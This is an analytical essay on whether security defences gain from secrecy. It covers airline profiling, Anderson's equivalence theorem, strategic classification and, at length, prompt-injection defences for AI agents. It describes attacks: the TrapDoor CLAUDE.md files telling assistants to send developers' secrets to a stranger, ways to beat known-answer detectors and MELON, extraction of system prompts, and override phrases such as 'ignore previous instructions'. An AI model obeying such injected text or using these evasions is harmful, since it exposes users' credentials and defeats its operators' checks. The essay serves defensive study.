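An attacker can sometimes learn what matters without discovering the rule. In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines introduced a system called CAPS, which compared passenger records with criteria developed by the FAA's security intelligence office. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) lists effectiveness, efficiency and economy of resources among the aims of such profiling. Airport staff could give most of their attention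 to the passengers CAPS selected.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that using secret profiles to choose passengers for extra checks made air travel less secure than random searches would. A terrorist group can send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing forbidden, and see whom the staff select. It can then give the attack to someone they left alone, without ever knowing the criteria. Leff points out in *An interesting article*, a travel blog post, that passengers know when someone has searched their bags or sent them to a special line, so they learn something about their profile even if the government keeps it secret.

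Suppose, with invented figures, that airport staff can search 10% of passengers. They could choose them all at random, or search the 8% who match a profile and another 2% at random. If the profile has a 60% chance of matching any given terrorist, an attacker who arrives without a rehearsal would be searched about 61% of the time, compared with 10% under random selection.

Suppose the group has eight members, the profile matches each one independently, and they fly often enough to learn which of them it matches. The probability that it matches all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, at least one member doesn't match and faces only the 2% random search. The profile is six times better than random selection against an attacker who hasn't rehearsed, but in those cases it is five times worse against one who has.

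This argument is strong because an attacker can test the system for the price of a plane ticket and see whether staff select them. But it only works if selection on one trip predicts selection on the next. The FAA could weaken that connection by changing the criteria frequently, and the airlines could search more people at random. Nershi similarly proposes random checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, with the likelihood of a check depending on the size of the trade. Launderers usually have large sums to move, so they would have to risk a check many times.

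Banks are better placed than airports because they can report a customer without the customer noticing. US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. One reason, according to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) from FinCEN and four banking regulators, is that disclosure could alert suspects and undermine investigations. A launderer whose split deposit goes through therefore can't tell whether the software missed it or the bank reported it.

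Even so, the statement lets banks discuss particular transactions with customers and tell them that suspected fraud may be behind an account closure, though it acknowledges that a reasonable person might deduce from such facts that a report exists. Honest customers also deserve some explanation when a payment fails.

### When secrecy slows everyone equally

Secrecy hinders defenders as well as attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2005) recalls proving in 2002 that, under standard assumptions, it makes no difference whether a system is open or closed if secrecy hinders both sides equally. Opening the system lets attackers find vulnerabilities faster, but it "helps the defenders exactly as much".

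The assumptions come from reliability growth theory, which studies how failures become rarer as people test and repair a product. A large program has some bugs that appear within minutes and others that appear once in ten years. Testers find the frequent ones first, so each additional hour of testing finds fewer bugs.

Suppose that people come across a certain bug at an average rate of q times per hour. It survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−qt), so it contributes q·e^(−qt) to the rate of new discoveries. Suppose also that there are as many bugs with rates between 0.1 and 1 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down. The density of bugs at rate q is then K/q for some constant K, and the total rate of discovery is

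∫ (K/q) · q·e^(−qt) dq = K/t.

In other words, twice as much testing leaves a system in which new bugs turn up half as often.

If closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find, the defenders' t hours of testing achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved in the open system. Someone with full access would then find the remaining bugs at the rate λK/t. Attackers lack that access and work λ times more slowly, so they find bugs at the rate (1/λ)·(λK/t) = K/t, the same rate as in the open system.

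For example, let K be 1 and suppose that defenders have tested an open system for 1,000 hours. An attacker then needs about 1,000 hours to find the next bug. If the system is closed and λ is 10, the same testing is equivalent to only 100 hours, so an attacker with the source code would need about 100 hours. An attacker without the code needs ten times as long, or about 1,000 hours.

The title's "in an ideal world" is important. Some readers took the theorem to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones, and Anderson recalls the consternation. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the original paper, presents the result as a way to study cases where something affects one side more than the other. If secrecy slows defenders by a factor of λ_D and attackers by λ_A, attackers find bugs at the rate

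(λ_D/λ_A) · K/t.

Secrecy doesn't slow a company's own testers if they can read everything, so λ_D is 1. If it slows attackers tenfold, they need 10,000 hours to find the next bug. But a company that relies on outside testers and threatens them with lawsuits may slow them tenfold and attackers only twofold. Attackers then find bugs five times as fast as they would in the open system. Park and Park's model of good and bad hackers gives another reason to expect secrecy to slow honest testers more than attackers, since bad hackers have more to gain from a difficult search.

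The theorem also assumes that once a bug is found, the defender can remove it. Like Park and Park's model, it therefore leaves out rules that stop working once attackers read them. Defenders gain little from publishing such a rule, because they already know it and may have nothing better to replace it with. These proxy rules are the clearest exception to Anderson's equivalence, and they are a reason for secrecy. Keeping them private does mean that the owner misses any better proxies outsiders could suggest.

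### When honest people have to guess the rule

Honest people, as well as attackers, often try to satisfy the rule, and a secret rule can mislead them. This problem belongs to strategic classification, the study of decision rules for people who change their behaviour to get a better result. Most of this work assumes that people know the rule, but *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that keeps its lending rule secret, so applicants have to infer it from other people's results.

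The bank uses a rule f. Applicants know only an estimate of it, f̂, and change their applications to satisfy the estimate if the change is worth the cost. Let err(f, f̂) be the share of applicants whom the bank then misjudges, and err(f, f) the share it would misjudge if they knew the rule exactly. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

When this is positive, the bank would make better decisions if it published its rule.

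A small error in the estimate can have a large effect. Suppose applicants with a credit score of 60 or more will repay, and anyone can add up to 10 points through tricks that don't make repayment more likely, such as opening extra credit cards. A bank that expects this sets the threshold at 70. If the threshold is public, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

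If the threshold is 70 but secret, and applicants believe it is 69, those with true scores from 60 to 69 raise them to exactly 69, and the bank rejects them all. Applicants between 69 and 70 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and are rejected too. The bank loses every good customer between 60 and 70 because of a one-point error. Overestimating does less harm. If applicants believe the threshold is 71, only those between 60 and 61 give up, because they think it is out of reach.

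Ghalme and colleagues prove a general condition under which secrecy hurts the bank. It concerns the applicants who would get a loan under the public rule but not under the secret one. Rejecting those who would have repaid adds to the bank's errors. Rejecting the rest corrects mistakes the public rule would have made, so the rest can't outnumber that rule's mistakes. If the whole group's share of applicants is more than twice the public rule's error rate, those who would have repaid must outnumber the rest, so secrecy makes the bank less accurate.

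They also simulated the effect with 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending company. When applicants knew the rule, the classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier judging applicants who had changed nothing (84%). When applicants had to work out the rule from a few examples, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about four points lower. With few examples, the secret rule also rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom the public rule would have approved. "Good" refers to Prosper's own risk scores, not to whether applicants repaid.

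Secrecy can help the bank in this model, making the price of opacity negative. The bank in these experiments also made the awkward choice of designing its rule for informed applicants and then not informing them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank able to predict the applicants' guesses could learn a rule suited to those guesses, though they consider such foresight less realistic.

The result of the loan example reverses if only dishonest people adapt. Suppose honest applicants submit their true scores, so the bank can set its threshold at 60, but fraudsters with scores below 60 can still add up to 10 points. If the threshold is public, those with scores of at least 50 get loans. If it is secret and they believe it is 59, they all fail because they stop one point short. A skill scanner's situation is closer to this, since most honest developers don't write their skills with its rules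 in mind. But the example allows only one attempt, and a fraudster who can reapply the next day will soon try 60.

Some honest developers have to change their skills because scanners occasionally flag harmless ones. If the rule that blocked a skill is secret, its developer doesn't know how much to change. The scanner's owner can help by identifying the line that caused the block, but an attacker who submits a skill would receive the same message.

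## The case for a public method with a replaceable secret

A third position follows Kerckhoffs's advice almost literally. The defender publishes the method and keeps only one value secret, which is random, different in every deployment and easy to change. Outside reviewers can then examine everything that might contain a mistake. An attacker who steals one company's value learns nothing about another's, and the company can replace the stolen value in seconds.

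Passwords and encryption have combined a public method with a replaceable secret for decades. This is harder to do for AI agents, because many of the secrets that their defenders call keys are not keys, and some real keys end up where an attacker's text can reach them.

### Three tests for a key

Whether a hidden detail works as a key depends on how many guesses an attacker would need to find it, whether using it reveals it, and how hard it is to replace.

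If a defender chooses a secret at random from N equally likely values, an attacker who tries them in turn needs about N/2 guesses on average. If some values are likelier than others, the attacker can start with those and needs fewer. How much of the secret leaks depends on what outsiders see when the defence runs. A sender whose message is refused learns that something in it broke a rule, whereas a company can sign a million documents without revealing its signing key. Replacing the secret can reduce protection, for example if the new rule misses attacks that the old one caught.

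A secret's strength in one respect can make up for its weakness in another. For example, a value that leaks every time the defender uses it can still be a good key if the defender draws a new one for each use.

The rules in a typical filter make a poor replaceable secret. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a filter for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Its rules include regular expressions, formulas that each match a family of similar phrases. Its designers took them from attacks in the research literature, which attackers can read too. According to *Security*, an online comparison of four AI agents, the open-source agent OpenClaw has a similar list in its public code. Both lists include "ignore previous instructions" and phrases that begin "you are now", so a third team's secret list would probably include them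 too. The bigger problem is that the rules are hard to replace. If attacks of a certain kind usually contain a certain phrase, a filter that looks for a different phrase will miss them.

A secret threshold is little better, because it has few possible values. SkillGate's confidence threshold of 0.7 is one of about a hundred at two decimal places. An attacker who could choose each submission's score would find it in only seven submissions, because each verdict would halve the remaining range. Real attackers can't control the scores that precisely, but they may not need to find the threshold, only to get one malicious skill through.

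A random token of eight bytes, by contrast, has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. At a million guesses a second, finding the right one would take nearly 300,000 years on average.

| Hidden detail | Guesses needed | Does use reveal it? | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex rule | Few, if it comes from published attacks | Partly, whenever the filter blocks a message | High, because the new rule must catch the same attacks |
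| Threshold | About 100 at most | Gradually, through the verdicts | Little effort, but the error rates change |
| Random 8-byte token | About 9 × 10¹⁸ on average | Depends on where the defender uses it | Almost nothing |

Keeping a regex rule secret doesn't make it a key. Supporters of this position would judge a scanner by what it catches once attackers know its rules, and would treat any security that secrecy adds as temporary. This standard is sound, but it offers little help to an owner whose only defence is a list of suspicious phrases. The position is more useful for instruction files, because some ways to protect them need only a secret key, or no secret at all.

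### Hashes and signatures

An owner can check CLAUDE.md for changes by comparing its fingerprint with the approved one. A hash function computes the fingerprint from the file, and changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and even an attacker who knows the function, the approved file and its fingerprint has no known way to write a malicious file with the same fingerprint.

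However, the attacker must not be able to replace the stored fingerprint. In NVIDIA's test with Codex, the doctored library was already running code in the build environment when it wrote its malicious AGENTS.md. Such a library could also update a list of fingerprints in the same folder. NVIDIA suggests security software on the developer's machine or central management of configuration files, either of which can prevent the library from changing the stored fingerprint. OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to make any changes in response to the test, so developers had to arrange such protection themselves.

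If the owner checks the file once an hour, the agent may follow an altered version for most of that hour. It is safer to check just before the agent reads the file.

If the owner computes the fingerprint with a secret key, they can store the fingerprint in the open and no longer have to stop attackers from changing it. But they must then keep the key secret. The checking program needs the key, and an agent on the same machine may be able to read it.

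A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The author signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The checking machine needs a genuine copy of the public key but holds no secret. Replacing the private key takes more work than changing a password, because every checker needs the new public key. According to *Security*, Claude Code requires a valid signature on the settings that a company's IT department sends to its machines.

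A signature proves only who approved a file. *The interpreter we forgot to sandbox*, a software developer's blog essay, describes a campaign called TrapDoor, which in May 2026 pushed 384 malicious versions of 34 packages to three public software registries. The attackers included CLAUDE.md files that told AI assistants to run a supposed security scan, which sent the developer's passwords and other secrets to a stranger. They also offered instruction files to well-known open-source projects, under titles that looked like routine documentation. If a project had accepted one, its next signed release would have carried the malicious instructions under a valid signature.

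The essay's author has spent much of the year adding signatures to software tools but still relies on reading the files. When a prompt or rules file changes, their automated build runs no AI step until they have reviewed the change. Even that review can fail, because the TrapDoor attackers wrote their instructions in invisible characters, which a reviewer needs software to reveal.

### Canary phrases in the system prompt

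Hashes and signatures protect a file before the agent reads it, but they can't show whether the agent still follows the file after reading a hostile web page. Some developers try to check this by planting a canary phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's input.

*System Prompt Fingerprinting* (Mnehmos) suggests a marker of two unrelated words and a four-digit number, which the system prompt tells the agent to include whenever someone asks about its instructions. If the marker is missing, the operator assumes that an injected instruction has displaced the real ones. *Rethinking LLM Security* (alepignaxnt, 2026) argues for such defences in general on the grounds that attackers typically control only the text that users submit, and can't reliably manipulate an instruction they can't see.

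The marker is hard to guess. If each word comes from a list of 2,000, there are 40 billion possibilities. But in Mnehmos's example of a healthy reply, the agent recites the marker to the user, while alepignaxnt's sample code removes it before the user sees the reply. Mnehmos acknowledges that anyone who can read the system prompt can copy its markers, and users have often talked models into revealing their prompts. Changing the marker is quick, but the owner has to know that it has leaked, and copying it leaves no trace.

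Mnehmos also proposes hidden habits, such as having an agent open its reply in a set way whenever a message contains exactly three question marks. These habits are implementation details, and an observer can learn them from the agent's replies.

A missing marker suggests that something is wrong, but the marker's presence is much weaker evidence of safety, even if the marker has stayed secret. This is because an injected instruction can add one harmful action and leave the rest of the system prompt in force, including the order to repeat the marker.

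### Random delimiters around untrusted text

A delimiter defence puts markers before and after outside text, such as an email, and warns the model that nothing between them is an instruction. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in agents, includes a version of this defence with fixed labels that name the kind of source, such as file content. Anyone who knows the label can write a fake closing marker into an email, so the text after it seems to come from outside the email.

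OpenClaw therefore puts eight new random bytes into the markers each time it wraps text. According to a comment in openskynet's *external-content.ts*, which appears to contain related code, the purpose is to prevent attackers from injecting fake markers. An attacker has to finish writing the email before OpenClaw generates the bytes, so they would have to guess one value out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a halfway version called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which picks a pair of delimiters at random from a public set of 84. An attacker who guesses at random has a 1 in 84 chance of being right on each attempt and a better than even chance of succeeding within 58 attempts. A leaked pair remains useful to an attacker because the program will pick it again.

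Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the set with a new pair for every request. They computed each pair from the time, a session number and 16 random bytes, and published the procedure. They ran one attack, a fixed text with disguised spelling and an urgent tone, 100 times against each version. Its success rate fell from 88% to 38% on a Llama 3.3 model. On a DeepSeek model it fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance.

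The design of the test makes it doubtful that secrecy caused the improvement on Llama. Dorzhiev and Liu wrote the attack text in advance without fitting it to any delimiter, and no delimiter leaked in these runs, so the attack should work equally well whether or not the delimiters are predictable. The new delimiters also look different from the old ones, with a long code and the words "begin" and "end", and this difference may have caused the improvement. Separating the two explanations would require a test with one fixed pair of delimiters in the new style.

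The results on leaks are clearer. When the attack text contained imitation markers, the model repeated its real delimiter in 47% of runs with the public set and in none with fresh pairs. When the attack text asked for the delimiter, the model revealed it in every run, whether the delimiter came from the public set or a fresh pair. Leaking a fresh pair does little harm because the next request uses a different one.

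The scheme cannot force the model to respect the boundary, and 38% of the urgent messages still succeeded when placed between two unguessable markers. The best models do better. *Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, reports a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. The same page warns that attackers who adapt have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time. It tells users to keep sandboxes, approvals and limits on tools for anything whose consequences they could not accept "on a bad day".

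### Known-answer detection

Another defence uses a model's tendency to obey injected instructions as a sensor. Before the agent reads a suspect text, the defender gives the text to a separate model, the detector, along with an instruction to repeat a secret string and ignore everything after it. If the detector repeats the string, the defender treats the text as clean. If it doesn't, it has presumably followed some other instruction, which must have come from the text. This is known-answer detection. If g is the detector, s(k) the instruction that contains the key k, and x the suspect text, the defender flags x when

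k ∉ g(s(k) + x).

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared this method with the other detectors of the time and found it the most effective. The method still missed attacks that left the detector following its original instruction.

#### DataSentinel

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this weakness. Following Kerckhoffs, they assumed that the attacker knows the detector's internal parameters and the wording of its instruction, and lacks only the key. The key is a random string of seven characters, and capital letters alone give about 8 billion possibilities.

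They aimed to make the detector more vulnerable, so that an injected instruction would reliably stop it from repeating the key. In each of three training rounds, they searched for attack wording that would hijack the agent's model but leave the detector able to repeat the key. They then trained the detector to fail to repeat the key after those texts and to repeat it after clean ones. The training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost 90 cents.

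In tests on 35,700 contaminated texts from nine kinds of attack, the DataSentinel detector missed at most 7% in any combination of attack and task. It flagged no more than about 1% of clean texts. Ordinary known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks.

Liu and colleagues also designed three attacks against known-answer detection. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attempts in all cases but one. It missed 87% when the agent's task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker wanted to corrupt that same judgement. An attacker can do this with misleading data and no new instruction, so there may be nothing to distract the detector.

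(The paper prints its default key. Anyone who uses the published settings unchanged shares a secret with every reader.)

#### The key in the same prompt

A few months later, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, agreed that attackers couldn't guess the key but showed that they didn't need to. The detector reads the key and the suspect text in one prompt, so an injected instruction can lead it to output the key even though the attacker has never seen it. In a test with 500 random keys, the detector output the right one 94.8% of the time.

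They then attacked DataSentinel with seven kinds of injected task, using 600 texts for each. It caught fewer than 13% of the attacks for six of the seven tasks, and only about 1.5% for one of those six. It did best on summarising, the task that Liu and colleagues had used in training, where it caught 53.5%. Up to 88% of the time, the attacks both evaded DataSentinel and made the agent's own model carry out the injected task.

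The arithmetic explains why the special training backfired. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detector ignores an injected instruction and repeats the key as the defender asked. Let ε₂ be the probability that it follows the injected instruction. An ordinary injected instruction produces something other than the key, so the detector misses it with probability ε₁. An instruction written to produce the key succeeds either way, and the detector misses it with probability

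ε₁ + ε₂.

DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by raising ε₂. If the detector always follows one instruction or the other, the two probabilities add up to 1 and it misses every such attack.

The measurements fit this account. DataSentinel missed between 46.5% and 98.7% of these attacks, depending on the task, while the same model without the special training missed between 4.5% and 11.7%. But that model is no solution either, because it caught most attacks by flagging nearly everything, including at least 79% of clean texts.

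Choudhary and colleagues doubt that hiding the wording of the detection instruction as well would help a defender. The detection instruction has a fixed answer, while the answer to a real task depends on the text, so an attacker could still write a text that makes a model respond differently to the two requests. They argue this from the structure of the defence and did not test it, but a defender has no obvious way to make the two requests alike.

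#### What secrecy added to MELON

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which adapted attacks to a range of published defences, also got past DataSentinel in every case it tried. In the paper's example, the injected text redefines the agent's task and does not involve the key. The attacks reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen tasks, about the same as with no defence.

The study also measured how much secrecy contributed to another defence, MELON. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injected instruction rather than the user. MELON relies on attackers not knowing about the dummy request.

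An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full access to its paper and code. Secrecy therefore stopped 19 attacks in every hundred, but 76 still succeeded. The hidden request is an implementation detail, since anyone who reads the paper knows what kind of request it is. Choosing new wording for it on each run would probably add little security, because the successful attacks exploited the fact that the second task was a summary.

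Known-answer detection can also fail without a clever attacker. *BASIS* (2026), a comparison of detectors, found that it performed close to chance on Qwen3 models, which repeated the key whether or not the text contained an injection, but substantially better on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo. A defender who switches the detector to a different model could therefore lose the defence even if the method and key stay the same.

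### Secrets inside and outside the context

A model's context is all the text it uses when it writes a reply, including the system prompt, files and web pages. A secret in the context is weaker than one outside it, no matter how many random characters the secret has.

A password check accepts an attempt x only if x = k. The attacker chooses x, but nothing in x can change the comparison, so a single guess at one of N values succeeds with probability 1/N. A known-answer detector computes g(s(k) + x), and a language model may treat part of x as an instruction about what to do with k. The attacker is in effect writing part of the program, so the chance of success depends on how the model responds to instructions, and a longer key doesn't reduce it. A random guess at seven capital letters succeeds about once in 8 billion attempts, while Choudhary and colleagues' injected instruction succeeded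 19 times in 20.

Fresh random delimiters are also in the model's context, but leaking them does less harm. An attacker needs the random value before writing the text to forge a closing marker, so a leak in the model's reply comes too late. But an attacker can fool a known-answer detector just by getting the key to appear in that same reply, so drawing a new key for every text gives no protection.

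The alternative is to have ordinary software check the secret before the model reads anything. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes this for whole prompts, on the ground that a language model "should not be trusted to police its own context". The application divides the prompt into segments and labels each one with its source, its type and a trust rating. It then computes a signature for each segment from the content C, the label M and a private key SK:

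σ = Sign(SK, H(C + M)),

where H is a hash function. A gateway outside the model checks every signature and rejects the entire prompt if one is wrong. Signing and checking add about two thousandths of a second to each request.

In Peh's test, two models rated restaurant reviews, some of which contained instructions to give an absurdly high score. The scheme reduced the number of successful attacks from 260 out of 300 to zero. Peh also put a forged "trusted" segment into one review, and the gateway rejected the prompt.

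The signatures caught the forgery, but they probably don't explain the other 300 results. The attacks in the main test did not forge labels, so every signature was valid. The defence changed what the models saw by adding an "untrusted" label to each review and a rule in the prompt against following any instructions in text with that label. The same labels might have worked just as well without signatures. Peh used one simple style of attack, did not adapt it to the defence, and describes the result as a proof of concept.

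*A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, also checks prompts before the model processes them, using a hash of each prompt's content, origin and other details. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash of text they wrote, so the check stops forgery only if computing the hash requires something the attacker lacks.

With any of these checks, a gateway can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a review came from an untrusted user, but the model may still do what the review tells it to do, so software outside the model also has to control what the agent can do. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a scheme called Encrypted Prompt, which attaches a list of permissions to each user's request. A server uses a pair of keys to check that nobody has altered the list, and the permissions block forbidden actions even if an injected instruction has misled the model.

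The agent Hermes applies the same caution to its own scanner. According to *Security*, it runs the scanner as a separate program and takes the verdict from the exit code (the number returned when the program ends) rather than the printed report, because the command under inspection might be able to influence that text. OpenClaw similarly advises users to keep secrets out of prompts and store them in the host machine's settings, where the model doesn't read them.

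## How quickly attackers learn hidden details

The value of hiding a detail depends on how long attackers take to learn it. Hiding it also means giving up outside review of the defence. Even an owner who wants that review can find secrecy worthwhile if attackers would need years to learn the detail, but secrecy adds almost nothing if they would need only an afternoon.

Attackers can learn a hidden detail in three ways. They can steal it or get it from a leak, take apart a copy of the product (reverse engineering), or send inputs to the defence and infer the detail from its responses. An owner can prevent reverse engineering by never handing out copies, but any defence that responds to strangers gives them at least a small chance of inferring its details.

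### Secret ciphers that came out

TETRA is a radio standard that the European standards organisation ETSI set in 1995. According to Crypto Museum's *TETRA*, police, ambulance services, railways and armies use it in more than 100 countries. ETSI published the standard but not its ciphers. Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* explains that only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see the ciphers.

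In July 2023 three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue announced that they had worked out the TETRA radio ciphers. According to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023), they bought a Motorola radio on eBay, used a vulnerable interface to run their own code on its main processor, and from there got into the chip that does the encryption. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) report five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

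The worst cipher, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which cuts the number of possible keys from about 10²⁴ to about 4 billion. An ordinary laptop can break it within seconds, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) blames secrecy for the flaws remaining unknown. The public did not know about them, but one of TEA1's developers said that the shorter key was a condition of export approval and was clearly visible in the code, Crypto Museum reports. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a conference presentation, adds that many manufacturers in different countries had the specifications, and that the most capable adversaries probably had them too, through a local manufacturer or theft. If so, the secrecy kept out independent researchers for 28 years but not the most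 capable adversaries.

Within months, ETSI changed its mind and announced that its committee had agreed to publish all the TETRA ciphers, including three it had introduced only the year before (ETSI, 2023). It said that keeping ciphers secret was common practice in the early 1990s, and acknowledged that public review lets people find flaws before a cipher is widely used.

The Mifare Classic is a contactless card that many cities adopted for transport tickets and many companies for door passes. Philips launched it in 1994 with a secret cipher and a 48-bit key. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz described how they had worked out much of the cipher from microscope photographs of the chip. Within a few months, in 2008, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen reconstructed the whole cipher by studying the messages between cards and readers, and showed that an attacker could recover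 keys and clone cards. The manufacturer sued to stop the Nijmegen group from publishing, but lost.

| Secret design | In use while secret | How outsiders learned it | What they then found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC4, a cipher in commercial software | 1987–1994 | Leak: someone posted the code anonymously on a mailing list | Statistical flaws, and by 2001 a practical way to recover Wi-Fi keys |
| A5/1, which encrypts GSM mobile calls | 1991–1999 | Partial leak in 1994, then reverse engineering of a phone | Attacks that an ordinary computer can run after long preparation |
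| Mifare Classic | 1994–2008 | Photographs of the chip, and inference from its messages | Key recovery and cloned cards |
| TETRA's TEA1 | 1990s–2023 | Reverse engineering of a radio | A key cut from 80 bits to 32 |
| TETRA's TEA3 | 1990s–2023 | Reverse engineering of a radio | An odd structure, but no practical attack |

A list like this makes secret designs look worse than they are, because it can't include designs that have never become public. Researchers also tend to choose targets where they suspect a flaw, and broken ciphers get more news coverage than sound ones. For example, the technical note *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* shows that TEA3's 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit ones. This looks at first like deliberate weakening, but the analysis did not lead to a practical attack.

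Suppose there are 100 secret designs and 20 of them are weak. If outsiders expose half of the weak ones and a tenth of the sound ones, a list of exposed designs will have 10 weak designs and 8 sound ones. More than half the list is weak, compared with a fifth of all designs. The dates of exposure are unreliable too. They leave out designs that are still secret, which makes exposure look faster than it is, and they record when the public found out, which may be long after the first attacker did.

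These ciphers also had to be inside every card, phone or radio. Nobody can buy a bank's alert thresholds on eBay.

### System prompts

The system prompt of an AI product can stay on the company's server too, but the model has it in context whenever it answers, and any user can ask the model about it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it printed all 6,973 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). The smaller agents that Claude Code directs refused at first, but revealed their prompts when Claude Code tried more persuasive tactics.

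Zheng and colleagues then built an agent that chooses among 28 questioning tactics and learns which ones work on each model. They report that it succeeded on all 41 commercial models they tested, and that a single request was enough for 33 of them.

This 100% is weaker than it sounds because it measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. An extraction counted as a success if repeated attempts produced answers with an average similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Only Grok produced the actual text of its prompt. About two thirds of the extractions contained little more than the model's identity and general principles, such as being helpful and honest, which a model could have learned in training.

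The evidence is better where Zheng and colleagues could compare the prompts they extracted with published versions. Their extracted version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity to the one xAI has published. Across five products, including Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the average was 0.70. The score for one of Claude Code's helper agents was 0.94. In that case the published version came from an outside group, Piebald AI, which had unpacked the program that Anthropic distributes to users and published the prompts inside. Anyone willing to do the same could read the prompts without persuading the model to reveal them. Zheng and colleagues warn that attackers could use extracted prompts to plan jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safety rules.

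Exact details are harder to extract than the gist. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 150 system prompts, some from public collections of leaked prompts, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A standard attack did worse as prompts grew longer and as the product showed users less of the model's output. Their own method produced text that was 75% similar to the real prompts in meaning but contained only 31% of the important keywords, such as the names of tools and restrictions. On six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers, the share of keywords ranged from 4% to 77%.

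This difference matters for implementation details, because an attacker who wants a threshold or a marker phrase needs it exactly. It also affects how one judges the simple precaution of telling a model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this ineffective because it reduced similarity by only 6%. Li and colleagues also found a modest fall in similarity, from 81% to 73%, but the share of keywords fell from 50% to 15%. They had not adapted their attack to the instruction, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

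Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much a stolen prompt helps an attacker. Prompt injections against the chatbot succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% with one. But the wording of the injection also changed, which seems to explain part of the increase. Injections that used the output of one older extraction method still succeeded 41% of the time, even though that method recovered less than 1% of the keywords.

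OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, added system prompt leakage to its list for language models in 2025. It advised developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renames the risk "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything in the context that is not meant for users and that an attacker can read back. The advice is sound even though the extraction figures are shaky, because an owner who puts a password in a prompt needs every extraction attempt to fail and can't easily tell whether one has succeeded.

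### Learning from the defence's responses

Attackers often need only one input that gets past a hidden rule. Adaptive evaluations test whether an attacker who adjusts to the defence can find such an input. Many tests still use a fixed list of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection detectors, explicitly excludes attackers who get feedback.

Defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list can still fail against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports. The researchers used automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by trial and error), mathematical optimisation and human contestants, choosing whichever seemed most likely to work on each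 defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add reminders or markers to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

These figures show that the defences were weak, but not how long a hidden detail would stay secret. The researchers deliberately used large amounts of computing power, and they gave the models they trained as attackers the section of each paper that explains the defence. Their search attack also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which few real products would reveal.

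Two of the results bear on secrecy. The search attack beat Google's Model Armor, a detector whose workings are proprietary, more than 90% of the time. It also beat two of the three open detectors more than 90% of the time. The human contestants, more than 500 people competing for $20,000, beat every challenge with only limited information about the defences, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed each attempt.

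#### Twenty-five rounds and five hundred

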